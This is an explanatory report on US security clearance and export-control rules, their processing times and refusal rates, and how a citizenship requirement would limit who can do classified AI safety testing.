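# Security clearance requirements and their effects on the AI safety workforce

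## What a security clearance is and who can hold one

A security clearance is an official finding that a government can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Clearances are now relevant to artificial intelligence because the US government has begun to treat the most capable AI models as a national security matter. This extends to AI safety work, which involves testing what the models can do, studying how they fail and reducing the dangers. If a government classifies this work, only people with clearances can do it. No published study has directly measured how that changes who does the work and how well they can do it, so any answer rests on indirect evidence about who can get a clearance, how long it takes and what comes with it.

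Clearance rules affect three groups working on AI safety. Government testers include the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body in the US Commerce Department that tests advanced models, and of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Staff at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, do safety work on their own systems. Outside researchers work in universities, in nonprofits such as Redwood Research and in firms that evaluate other people's models. LawAI, a legal research organisation, interviewed practitioners in government, industry, universities and nonprofits for its report *Building AI Surge Capacity*, and concluded that most of the relevant US expertise sits outside government. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, while government teams are small and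 overextended. LawAI's conclusion is a judgment based on interviews rather than a head count, but it explains why clearance rules matter so much in this field, since an agency that wants outside experts in a classified test has to clear them first.

US officials classify information as Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Secret and Top Secret are the levels that matter for AI work. Some intelligence material is also classed as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which requires separate approval in addition to a clearance.

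### From sponsor to access

A machine-learning researcher who is a US citizen cannot apply for a security clearance herself, even if her employer has agreed to test its models for a US agency against classified information about cyberattacks. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), published in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal regulations, requires her employer to first determine that she needs classified access to carry out a classified contract. The employer must limit its requests to the smallest number of people the contract requires, and may not use them to build up a "cache" of cleared employees. It may put forward only its own employees and consultants. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), published in the Federal Register and since amended, is the presidential order on which the clearance system is based, and it similarly bars government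 agencies from requesting or approving more clearances than they need.

These limits affect safety researchers outside the labs. A university group or nonprofit without a classified contract has no sponsor and cannot have its staff cleared before a need arises. An agency can still take on an outside expert as its own consultant and process that person under its own procedures. A company with a classified contract may start the process before a recruit's first day if the recruit has accepted a written offer and will start work within 45 days of approval.

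The researcher then fills in Standard Form 86, the "Questionnaire for National Security Positions", which the regulation still named in July 2026. Her company's facility security officer, the employee who manages its security obligations, checks that the form is complete and may not use the answers for anything else. She gives fingerprints and proves her citizenship with a birth certificate, passport or naturalisation certificate. To get access, she must also consent in writing to investigators obtaining her bank records, credit reports and records of foreign travel. Her consent lasts while she has access and for three years afterwards, but investigators may use it only on stated grounds, such as unexplained wealth.

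The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most US background investigations. Investigators use automated record checks where possible and interviews to follow up on concerns. A Secret clearance requires a less extensive investigation than Top Secret or SCI. Some agencies also require a polygraph. Applicants wait from months to more than a year.

Next comes adjudication, the decision to grant or refuse. The Director of National Intelligence, in the role of Security Executive Agent, sets the criteria for the whole executive branch, as ODNI, the director's office, explains. They appear in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), better known as directive SEAD-4, which contains 13 guidelines:

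- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behaviour
- personal conduct
- financial considerations
- alcohol consumption
- drug involvement and substance misuse
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

Under the directive, adjudicators judge the "whole person" by weighing favourable and unfavourable information together. They consider how serious any misconduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was at the time and how likely it is to recur. Concerns under a single guideline can still be enough for a refusal. The burden falls on the applicant, because "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". An adjudicator who is unsure about an applicant therefore has to refuse, even where a hiring manager might take a chance.

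Foreign influence is probably the guideline that affects AI researchers most, because many of them have studied, published or worked with people from other countries. Under SEAD-4, contact with a foreign relative, friend or professional associate can disqualify an applicant if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation. So can sharing a home with someone who creates that risk, or holding substantial property abroad. The adjudicator considers which country is involved and whether its government is known for targeting Americans to obtain secrets. Deep and long-standing ties to the United States count in the applicant's favour. The directive also prohibits discrimination by national origin. A naturalised citizen born in China can therefore apply on the same terms as someone born in the United States, but an adjudicator will look harder at her if her parents still live in China.

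If the decision is favourable, the researcher signs a witnessed nondisclosure agreement that limits what she may say afterwards. To see a particular piece of classified information, she must also have a need to know, meaning that someone who already holds it has determined that she requires it for a government task. A cleared researcher who tests one company's model has no right to see classified findings about a competitor's. *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* (Aftergood, 2021) reported that 4,243,937 people were eligible for classified information in the 2019 fiscal year, but only about two-thirds of them had access to any.

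A cleared person remains under scrutiny for as long as she stays eligible. Agencies used to reinvestigate cleared people at long intervals, but have been replacing those reviews with continuous vetting, in which automated checks of police and other records flag problems as they occur. More than two million people, nearly half the cleared population, were enrolled by January 2021, according to Aftergood. Her employer must also report adverse information about her. If she moves to another cleared employer, the new agency should normally accept the earlier investigation and decision. A safety researcher who once worked in defence can therefore join a classified project much sooner than an equally skilled colleague who never did.

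### Interim access, SCI and cleared companies

Officials may grant an applicant temporary eligibility, still commonly called an interim clearance, before the full investigation is finished if they have found nothing adverse about her. It normally lasts a year at most. They can withdraw it if something turns up, and she cannot appeal. An interim clearance does not give all the access that a final one would, because the authority in charge of sensitive compartmented information (SCI) decides separately whether to accept it. That authority also decides on SCI access for people with final clearances so, for example, a Top Secret clearance alone does not admit an AI tester to a briefing based on intercepted communications.

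The researcher's employer also needs approval, called a facility clearance. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out the terms. A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared company must sponsor it, because the company needs classified access to bid for a contract or take part in one. The company must be organised under US law and located in the United States. Its senior manager, its facility security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat programme must all hold clearances, and the last two must be US citizens. Foreign owners or investors must not have so much control or influence that the company's access would harm the national interest. Until the company is approved, none of its employees may see classified information in connection with the contract, even if they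 already have personal clearances.

A frontier lab with money, lawyers and an agency willing to sponsor it can manage these conditions. They are harder for a nonprofit with a dozen staff, which would have to find a sponsor and put its own director through the process. An evaluation organisation set up under British law cannot meet them at all. The British government has to vouch for it to Washington through official channels, and American contractors cannot rely on the organisation's own word.

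The storage rules in the eCFR require contractors to keep classified material in approved safes, vaults built to a federal standard, or specially constructed open storage areas. Rooms for SCI must meet a separate standard. The regulation defines access as the "ability and opportunity" to gain knowledge of classified information, so an uncleared colleague who can read it on someone else's screen has access. An AI company that wants to do classified testing therefore needs different rooms, computers and habits from those of an ordinary software office, where engineers share screens and documents by default.

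### The citizenship rule and its one exception

Executive Order 12968 reserves eligibility for US citizens, with a narrow exception. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states, "Non-U.S. citizens do not qualify for a security clearance." The restriction applies to permanent residents (green-card holders), even those who have lived in the country for decades. Because the rule depends on citizenship, not birthplace, counts of foreign-born researchers overstate the number it excludes.

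Non-citizens can sometimes get a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which DCSA distinguishes from a clearance. It lets them see specified classified information for one programme or project and ends with that project. A company can obtain one only if the person has unique or unusual skills urgently needed for a specific government contract and no cleared or clearable US citizen is readily available. Investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life, which may be difficult if the person spent most of them in a country that does not cooperate with American officials.

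Applying for a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) for a non-citizen takes more paperwork than applying for a citizen's clearance. The company must first obtain either a written decision that the government may disclose the information to that person or an export licence from the State Department. A senior official responsible for the contract must endorse the application, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) must receive an approved plan for controlling the technology. The applicant then undergoes the same tier of investigation as a citizen seeking Top Secret clearance, even though an LAA never goes above Secret. Non-citizens cannot have interim access while they wait.

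What the holder may see is narrower still. An LAA does not cover:

- Top Secret information
- nuclear weapons data under the Atomic Energy Act
- intelligence information
- communications security information
- material that another government has supplied
- anything that US officials have not cleared for release to the holder's country of citizenship

LAA holders also cannot access NATO information, except under a provision for citizens of member countries working on a specific NATO contract. STIG Viewer's *V 245764* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department inspection checklist, requires inspectors to confirm that LAA holders have no uncontrolled access to safes, vaults and secure rooms, and that a cleared US citizen keeps the material under continuous supervision.

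These exclusions affect the most sensitive kinds of AI testing. A tester may need to know the classified answer to check whether a model reveals how to design a nuclear weapon, and a test based on what hostile hackers are doing may draw on intelligence. An LAA gives access to neither kind of information. It could help a lab keep one exceptional non-citizen on one Secret-level project, but the rule's wording leaves little room to use it for a whole team.

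### Export law draws the line elsewhere

Export controls also restrict what foreign staff may see, and are easily confused with clearance rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) define a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

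Some non-citizens do not count as "foreign persons". BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* exempt citizens, green-card holders and protected persons such as refugees and people with asylum. The FAQs date from before 2013, but the current statute, in the copy at CustomsMobile, makes the same exemptions. Anyone else in the country, including a researcher on a work or student visa, is a foreign person.

An employer needs a licence to share technology with a foreign person only if the technology is controlled, sending it to that person's country would require a licence, and no exception applies. Two visa holders in the same office may therefore have different access because one is British and the other Chinese. Published technology is exempt, and so is fundamental research, which BIS defines as work that researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security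 restrictions. Much academic safety research qualifies as fundamental research, but confidential work inside a frontier lab generally does not.

The State Department applies a stricter rule to military technology under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, ITAR counts every country where a foreign person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. If an Indian engineer becomes a British citizen, the Commerce Department treats the engineer as British, but the State Department still counts India as well.

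It is unsettled how far these rules apply to AI safety work. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues that a model's answers can be controlled technology in some cases, so a tester who probes an unreleased model for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber dangers might receive a deemed export by reading the output. The paper says labs may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests, because the State Department's policy is to deny them licences. This argument depends on what a particular model produces, which a lab cannot always know in advance, and it would not restrict most ordinary work with models. The Commerce Department went much further in June 2026, when for 18 days it required a licence for any foreign person to access two Anthropic models, whatever they produced.

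Under the clearance system, nobody can see classified information until the government approves them individually. Under export controls, a company's staff can use controlled technology unless their nationality means the company needs a licence. Clearances apply only to information the government has classified, whereas export controls can cover technology that a private company developed with its own money and has never shown to an agency.

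| Status in the United States | Classified information | Export-controlled technology |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen, by birth or naturalisation | Eligible for a clearance at any level, subject to sponsorship, investigation and need to know | No deemed-export licence |
| Green-card holder | No clearance; at most an LAA, up to Secret, for one project | No deemed-export licence |
| Visa holder | No clearance; at most an LAA, up to Secret, for one project | Employer needs a licence if an export to the person's country would need one and no exception applies |

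Green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum cannot hold a security clearance, but they can read a frontier lab's source code, work on its unreleased models and run its internal safety tests without an export licence. If a government agency brings classified threat information to those tests, they have to leave the room unless they hold a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) that covers it.

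## How long clearance takes, and who is refused or put off

Contractors' employees wait an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance: 20 for initiation (submitting and checking the application), 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, made up of 21, 59 and 117. DCSA officials gave these figures on 2 September 2026 at a public meeting of the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where officials and contractors discuss clearance policy (announced in Information Security Oversight Office [ISOO], 2026). ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reported them. DCSA has published no figures for a later quarter.

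The contractor figures matter most for AI safety because staff of frontier labs, evaluation firms and nonprofits would normally go through clearance as contractors' employees. CAISI's staff are federal civilians, a group with no separate published average.

No law sets a deadline for processing clearances. Jones explains in *DCSA Processing Times*, an employer guide on a job board for cleared workers, that Congress repealed the 60-day standard in December 2023 and replaced it with one that sets no number of days.

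### Why official figures disagree

Official averages published in 2026 for Top Secret clearance times range from 57 to 243 days. The 57-day average covers only one stage of the process, and the others differ in whose cases they include.

Until mid-2026 the government left the slowest tenth of cases out of its average processing times, following a standard that Congress set in 2004. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials that oversees vetting reform, began counting every case for April to June 2026 and published both sets of averages in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Top Secret-level investigations averaged 67 days under the old method and 82 under the new one, and Secret-level investigations averaged 49 and 57. The old method probably understated the wait most for the kind of applicant common in AI research. William Henderson, a retired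 clearance investigator, wrote on ClearanceJobs that cases involving foreign ties, drugs or debts can take much longer than average.

The government-wide averages also include large numbers of military recruits, and Henderson says this is why they differ from the contractor averages. For October to December 2025, when both series still used only the fastest 90 percent of cases, ClearanceJobs reported averages of 227 days for contractors at Top Secret and 156 at Secret. The government-wide averages were 205 and 92 days.

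The Performance Accountability Council announced that investigations took 57 days in January to March 2026, the fastest pace in over a decade, but the whole clearance process took 148 days that quarter. The Council's next report gave 90 days for the same quarter's investigations and did not explain the change. The 57-day figure may describe only the end of the quarter.

| Average for an initial clearance | Period | Cases counted | Top Secret | Secret |
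|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process | Reported September 2026 | All | 243 days | 197 days |
| Contractors, whole process | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90 percent | 227 days | 156 days |
| Whole government, whole process | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90 percent | 205 days | 92 days |
| Whole government, whole process | January–March 2026 | Fastest 90 percent | 148 days | 85 days |
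| DCSA investigation stage only | April–June 2026 | All | 82 days | 57 days |
| DCSA investigation stage only | April–June 2026 | Fastest 90 percent | 67 days | 49 days |

The change of method makes it hard to tell whether contractors' waits are getting longer. Counting every case added 15 days to the government's average for Top Secret investigations and 8 days to its average for Secret ones. If it added about as much to the contractor totals, it would explain nearly all of the rise from 227 to 243 days at Top Secret, but little of the rise from 156 to 197 at Secret. The rest of the Secret increase could be a real slowdown, or very slow adjudications that the old method left out.

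Older figures are even less reliable. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 42 timeliness statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 36 of them inaccurate. Most of the errors arose because DCSA removed the slowest tenth of cases separately at each stage, instead of removing them once and averaging each stage over the remaining cases. This made every stage look shorter than it was. For example, the General Services Administration's average for initiation was given as 28 days instead of 36. The sample was too small to give an error rate for the whole government, but the faulty method affected 95 percent of completed clearances. DCSA used it from fiscal 2020 and corrected it from the start of fiscal 2025.

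GAO also found that the official count of processing time started only when applicants submitted their forms. It left out up to 15 days that they might spend filling in and correcting the forms. Officials planned to include that time from fiscal 2026.

The longer trend is clearer for the government as a whole than for contractors. Czyz (2026), a GAO director, told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that Top Secret times lengthened from fiscal 2022 to 2025. In early 2025 the fastest 90 percent of cases averaged 206 days, against a goal of 114. Some of the apparent rise may come from DCSA's corrected method. The government-wide average peaked at 220 days in the summer of 2025 and fell to 148 by early 2026. Contractors' times improved much less. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2025) gave Top Secret totals of 239 to 249 days, close to current totals.

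### The backlog has moved to adjudication

DCSA had about 259,000 investigations pending in autumn 2024, according to the Performance Accountability Council. It had cut that to about 109,000 by the end of 2025 and 101,000 by March 2026. The number rose again in the spring quarter but stayed well below its 2024 peak. The Council's main report gives 121,000 for that quarter, but its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives more than 152,000. The supplement attributes the increase to requests from the military and other agencies and to follow-up cases on people who already hold clearances, which tripled from 9,000 to 27,000. DCSA officials told the September meeting that demand for initial investigations had been high since February, including from contractors.

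Clearing the old investigations sent many cases to the adjudicators. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record Donna McLeod, a DCSA adviser, saying in March that about 3,000 Top Secret-level and 9,000 Secret-level cases were awaiting adjudication. She expected adjudication times to improve by the next quarter because staff were closing the straightforward new cases quickly, but the September figures showed no improvement.

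The backlog is now more in adjudication than in investigation. Adjudication takes up 52 percent of a contractor's average wait for a Top Secret clearance and 59 percent for a Secret one. In early 2024 it averaged 20 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2024), but that figure leaves out cases delayed by a computer fault, so the comparison with today's 126 days is rough. The current average may also overstate the wait a new applicant will face, because it covers cases that adjudicators finished in the quarter, and closing old files pushes it up.

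Faster investigations would therefore help less than they once did. The Performance Accountability Council has a goal of 45 days for a Top Secret-level investigation and 15 for its adjudication. If DCSA met the investigation goal for contractors and nothing else changed, the 243-day total would fall to 191 days. Meeting the adjudication goal would bring it down to 132.

The government is trying to speed up adjudication partly by letting software approve cases with few or no issues. Agencies approved more than 102,000 people this way in 2025. A researcher with parents in China or a long foreign work history would probably still need a human adjudicator.

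National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) is the wider computer system behind the reforms. The Defense Department expected to finish it in 2019 and now aims for the end of fiscal 2027. Czyz told Congress that its schedule was still unreliable, and that since April 2025 officials had pushed back at least 46 percent of the NBIS milestones in the reform plan.

A government shutdown can also delay clearances. During the 2025 shutdown, DCSA told contractors in its *NISP Notification* that, for any clearance request submitted from noon on 3 November, a government official had to certify by name that the person was necessary for work exempt from the shutdown. New requests for an AI evaluation project that wasn't exempt would have had to wait.

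### What 243 days costs a testing team

Suppose an agency wants 20 uncleared researchers to run a classified test of a new model. If each waits the average 243 days, the project loses up to 4,860 person-days of classified work, or 13.3 person-years.

That loss is an upper limit. Some of the 20 may already hold clearances, some may get interim access, and the others can do unclassified work while they wait. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people going through vetting start work before the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. These early decisions averaged 24 days for the Top Secret tier in the spring of 2026. If all 20 researchers could start that soon, the loss would fall to 480 person-days. But an early decision to let someone start a job is different from an interim clearance for a contractor's employee, and starting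 early may be of little use if the test draws on SCI, which needs its own approval. Jones found no published waiting times for either these interim clearances or SCI approval.

Frontier labs often release new models in less time than it takes to get a Top Secret clearance. Anthropic published the safety report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation published a test score for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. 9to5Mac reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Reuters reported the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. These dates are 45, 39 and 21 days apart. An average Top Secret applicant who started on 1 January would have received a clearance on 1 September, after the first three of these models were already out.

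A researcher cleared to test one model would not have to start again for the next, because a clearance belongs to the person and lasts beyond one test. The delay mainly affects an organisation's first classified project and each new uncleared recruit. A lab that began clearing staff in 2025 would have been in a much better position by the summer of 2026, but labs may not request clearances before a contract requires them, which limits how far ahead they can plan.

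Getting a secure facility approved can take longer than getting staff cleared. Christopher Stolkey, who represents contractors on the NISPPAC, told its March meeting that official approval of secure facilities was taking 12 to 18 months. That figure is a contractor's estimate, not an official statistic. If a lab started both processes at the same time, its cleared staff could have nowhere to do classified work for another four to ten months.

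The fee for a clearance is probably a small part of the cost to an AI company. DCSA charges standard prices for investigations, and its computer system, NBIS, adds a little more. Czyz reported that NBIS will cost $2.2 billion from fiscal 2025 to 2031 and that DCSA conducts about two million investigations a year, which works out to roughly $160 per investigation. Salaries are a larger expense. If a researcher earned $300,000 a year and could do nothing useful while she waited, 243 days would cost her employer about $200,000. Most employers would find her other work, so the main loss is what she would have contributed to the classified project.

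### Refusals and past drug use

The government refuses few of the people whose cases it decides. Perry Russell-Hunter, director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, told the March 2026 meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the ISOO minutes. His office reviews the government's written statement of reasons before officials can refuse or revoke a contractor employee's clearance. It reviewed 1,024 of these statements in the past year and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong.

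If the 98 percent approval rate applied to the 20 researchers, probably none would be refused. But the rate includes reinvestigations of people who already held clearances. It leaves out non-citizens, who cannot apply, and people whose employers never put them forward. It may also leave out applicants who withdraw when a problem comes up. Foreign ties could raise the refusal rate for AI researchers, but no official statistics separate applicants by occupation.

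Some applicants worry more about past drug use than the rules justify. The drug guideline in SEAD-4 sets no minimum number of years since last use. Any illegal use raises a concern, but adjudicators can set aside old or infrequent use that is unlikely to recur. An applicant can help her case by signing a statement that she will abstain, acknowledging that she could lose her clearance if she uses drugs again. Using drugs while holding a clearance is a separate ground for concern, as is refusing to commit to stopping.

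Current drug use is a much more serious obstacle than past use. Federal law bars agencies from granting a clearance to anyone who is an unlawful user of a controlled substance or addicted to one. Cannabis counts even in states that have legalised it, because the guideline follows federal law. A researcher in San Francisco who used cannabis last weekend and plans to continue will have trouble getting a clearance. One who tried it a few times at university and stopped years ago will probably be cleared if she discloses it where the form asks. Lying about it creates a new problem under the personal conduct guideline.

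### Moving a clearance between agencies

A researcher who already holds a clearance can often start a new classified job within days. The Council reported that accepting an existing clearance took up to two days in the spring of 2026, compared with 243 days for a new one. The two-day figure covers only moves within the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, so it doesn't show how long a cleared defence researcher would wait to join a classified project at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. In January 2024, GAO reported that ODNI lacked reliable data on how often agencies accepted each other's clearances.

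Contractors' complaints suggest that some of these moves are much slower. Their representatives told the March meeting that problems with nominating people for SCI access had gone unresolved for more than a year. Jeff Spinnanger, a Defense Department official, praised an Air Force pilot programme that had cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work. ODNI is also building a system to speed up transfers within the intelligence agencies.

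Continuous vetting has also created delays. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled in it. An unresolved alert can stop an enrolled worker from moving to a new contract or programme, even while they continue in their current job. Contractors asked DCSA in September how long alerts take to resolve, and officials promised to develop better figures. Alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 by the middle of 2025, according to Czyz.

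### People who never apply

Processing records begin when someone applies, so they don't include people the process deters from applying. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that "many otherwise qualified candidates" have given up on government work rather than go through vetting, but it does not give their number or say how many had technical skills.

Deterring applicants could matter more in AI than in most fields, because a researcher put off by a long wait and questions about her foreign friends can do similar safety work at a frontier lab without a clearance. She would not appear in the refusal figures or the waiting times. DCSA plans to start surveying people about their experience in December 2027, but the survey will be part of the background investigation, so it will miss people who never applied.

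## How many AI researchers a citizenship rule would exclude

Clearance records leave out non-citizens, so estimates of how many AI researchers a citizenship rule would exclude have to start from data on where researchers come from. These data suggest that 60 to 70 percent of leading researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. The share who are non-citizens is lower because many have become U.S. citizens. Government data on citizenship and visas suggest that roughly 30 percent of established researchers are non-citizens, as are half or more of those who recently finished a doctorate.

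### Counts by origin

The figure of roughly 70 percent that Just Security cites comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For 2010 to 2021, its analysts listed the 100 US-affiliated authors with the most AI papers, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, which combines the two measures. The lists overlapped and contained 217 people. The analysts classed 70 percent of them as "foreign-born or foreign-educated", based on CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, 10 from Britain and nine from Taiwan.

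That broad category includes anyone who was born, went to high school or studied for any degree abroad, so an American with a master's from Oxford would count, but it leaves out people whose background was unclear. The analysts had no information about citizenship or visas, and told readers to treat the results as general trends.

CSET's sample also looks different from the staff of a frontier lab. About three-quarters of the 217 held university posts when they published the papers, and most were late in their careers or retired by September 2022, when the data end. By then 13 percent of the foreign-born or foreign-educated group, about 20 people, no longer had a US affiliation.

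Conference papers give a younger sample, because many of their authors are still graduate students. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, reports where authors at the 2022 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) earned their undergraduate degrees. NeurIPS is one of the most selective conferences in the field. MacroPolo sampled 867 authors of 186 papers, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Among authors at US institutions, 38 percent had first degrees from China and 37 percent from the United States, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, so 63 percent had earned theirs outside the United States.

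A one-point lead is too small to support the claim by VnExpress, a Vietnamese news site, that Chinese graduates outnumbered American ones. The margin of error was 7 points for the whole sample and larger for any part of it.

The newest count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026 as a successor to the tracker. It covers more than 10,000 authors, about 40 percent of everyone with a paper at NeurIPS 2025. This removes most of the sampling error, but Ma and Yang processed the records with AI tools, which may have made mistakes. Among authors working in the United States, the share with first degrees from Chinese universities rose 4 percentage points from 2022, which would make it about 42 percent.

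Three of Carnegie's other figures imply that about a third of US-based authors had American first degrees and about two-thirds had earned theirs abroad. Thirteen percent of all authors had American first degrees, 89 percent of that group worked in the United States, and 34 percent of all authors worked there.

An undergraduate degree is a poor guide to citizenship. The method counts a researcher who graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing as Chinese, even if they became an American ten years ago. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives an opposite example, Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China but took his first degree at Berkeley, so the method would count him as American. MacroPolo itself described 42 percent of the 2022 authors as "foreign nationals" working in another country, although its staff had recorded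 degrees, not citizenship.

Some figures attributed to MacroPolo are best ignored. Just Security cites MacroPolo's tracker as showing that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions. The same number appears on a website called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which is labeled "Version 3.0" and said to use 2025 conference data, although MacroPolo closed in 2025. Carnegie found that 69 percent of Chinese-educated authors worked in China, so the two figures cannot both be right.

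None of these counts separates AI safety researchers from the rest of the field or records citizenship. Just Security says that figures for individual companies are not public. A safety team that hires from the same doctoral programmes as the rest of its lab probably has a similar mix of nationalities, while a policy nonprofit in Washington may have a higher share of Americans.

### From origin to citizenship

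The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) reports that 54 percent of foreign-born workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) from the 30 largest countries of origin held US citizenship in 2023. The rate varies greatly by country of birth. The percentages below are based on *Citizenship status of foreign-born STEM workers* (2026), a table from the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES).

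| Place of birth | Foreign-born STEM workers, 2023 | Not US citizens |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,041,654 | 59% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 494,617 | 48% |
| Canada | 150,059 | 43% |
| United Kingdom, including England | 120,886 | 32% |
| Korea | 175,861 | 31% |
| Iran | 91,838 | 27% |
| Taiwan | 85,248 | 23% |
| Germany | 151,403 | 18% |

The German figure is low because 62 percent of these workers were US citizens from birth. Many are probably children of US soldiers stationed in Germany, and a count by birthplace would still class them as foreign.

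Applying these rates to CSET's 217 researchers gives a rough estimate of 24 non-citizens among the 50 from China, eight among the 14 from India, three among the 10 from Britain and two among the nine from Taiwan. About 69 others came from elsewhere or had only studied abroad. At 42 percent, the rate for all foreign-born STEM workers, 29 of them would be non-citizens. The total would be 66, so only 30 percent of the 217 might be non-citizens, although 70 percent are "foreign-born or foreign-educated."

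The rates may fit AI researchers badly, because the STEM category also includes nurses and mechanics. For CSET's group, 30 percent is probably too high, since people near the end of their careers have had decades to naturalise. The estimate for a broader group is similar. NCSES found that in 2021, 58 percent of people with doctorates working as computer and mathematical scientists were foreign-born. If 42 to 48 percent of those were non-citizens, non-citizens made up 24 to 28 percent of the whole group.

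Recent graduates are much less likely to be citizens. NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* covers the 2,595 people who earned such doctorates at US universities in 2024. Of these, 57.7 percent held temporary visas, 37.1 percent were citizens or permanent residents, and the rest did not give their status. At least 57.7 percent were therefore ineligible for a clearance, and the true share also includes any green-card holders, whom NCSES groups with citizens. Across all of science and engineering, temporary visa holders earned 38 percent of the doctorates whose recipients reported their citizenship, according to NCSES.

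Some of these graduates leave the country and so drop out of the US workforce. Jauregui-Volpe's *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering* reports that 73 percent of temporary visa holders who graduated between 2017 and 2019 (32,650 of 44,450) were still in the United States in 2023. If 2024 computing graduates on visas stay at that rate and all their classmates stay, those who graduated on visas will make up about half of the graduates remaining after four to six years. The proportion could be higher in AI. An earlier CSET study found that 91 percent of Chinese students with AI doctorates were still in the country five years after graduating. If the 2024 graduates on visas stayed at that rate, their share would be 55 percent.

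Few of them could become citizens that quickly. US law normally requires five years as a permanent resident before naturalisation, or three for someone married to a citizen. People born in India or China can wait much longer than that for the green card itself, because Congress limits the share of employment-based green cards for natives of any one country each year. These two countries supply a large part of the field. NCSES's *Nearly Half of 2023 U.S. Doctorate Recipients with Temporary Visas* (2025) reports that almost half of that year's visa-holding doctoral graduates, in all subjects, came from them.

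Doctoral students in computing typically graduate at about 31, seven years after starting graduate school. A student who received a green card on graduation day could become a US citizen at about 36, some 12 years after starting graduate school. Any wait for the green card adds to this. Reluctance to become a citizen explains little of the delay, since about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top AI doctoral programmes said they planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship once they could, according to CSET's *Voices of Innovation*.

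### What the rule does to 100 researchers

Suppose an agency wants to draw a classified testing team from 100 researchers. A citizenship rule would exclude about 30 of them if the group resembles the established researchers in CSET's study. It might exclude 50 at a lab that hires mostly people a few years past their doctorates. At the extreme, it could exclude 70 in a university group made up largely of graduate students. VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, reported in 2023 that 70 percent of graduate students in AI-related fields in the United States came from another country, citing the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group.

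Not every citizen will agree to be vetted. The table below shows how many of the 100 researchers could start the clearance process at assumed acceptance rates. The rates are illustrative, not survey results.

| Non-citizens among 100 researchers | Citizens | If 90% of citizens accept vetting | If 70% accept | If 50% accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 63 | 49 | 35 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 35 | 25 |
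| 70 | 30 | 27 | 21 | 15 |

In the middle case, the citizenship rule excludes 50 of the 100 people, and another 15 would be unwilling to apply. The other 35 could apply, and about one of them would be refused at the usual 98 percent approval rate.

A lab that needed 20 applicants would have to employ 32 suitable researchers in the most favourable case, 58 in the middle one and 134 in the least favourable. A company with hundreds of safety and security researchers could meet any of these requirements, but an evaluation firm with 30 staff would be too small even in the most favourable case.

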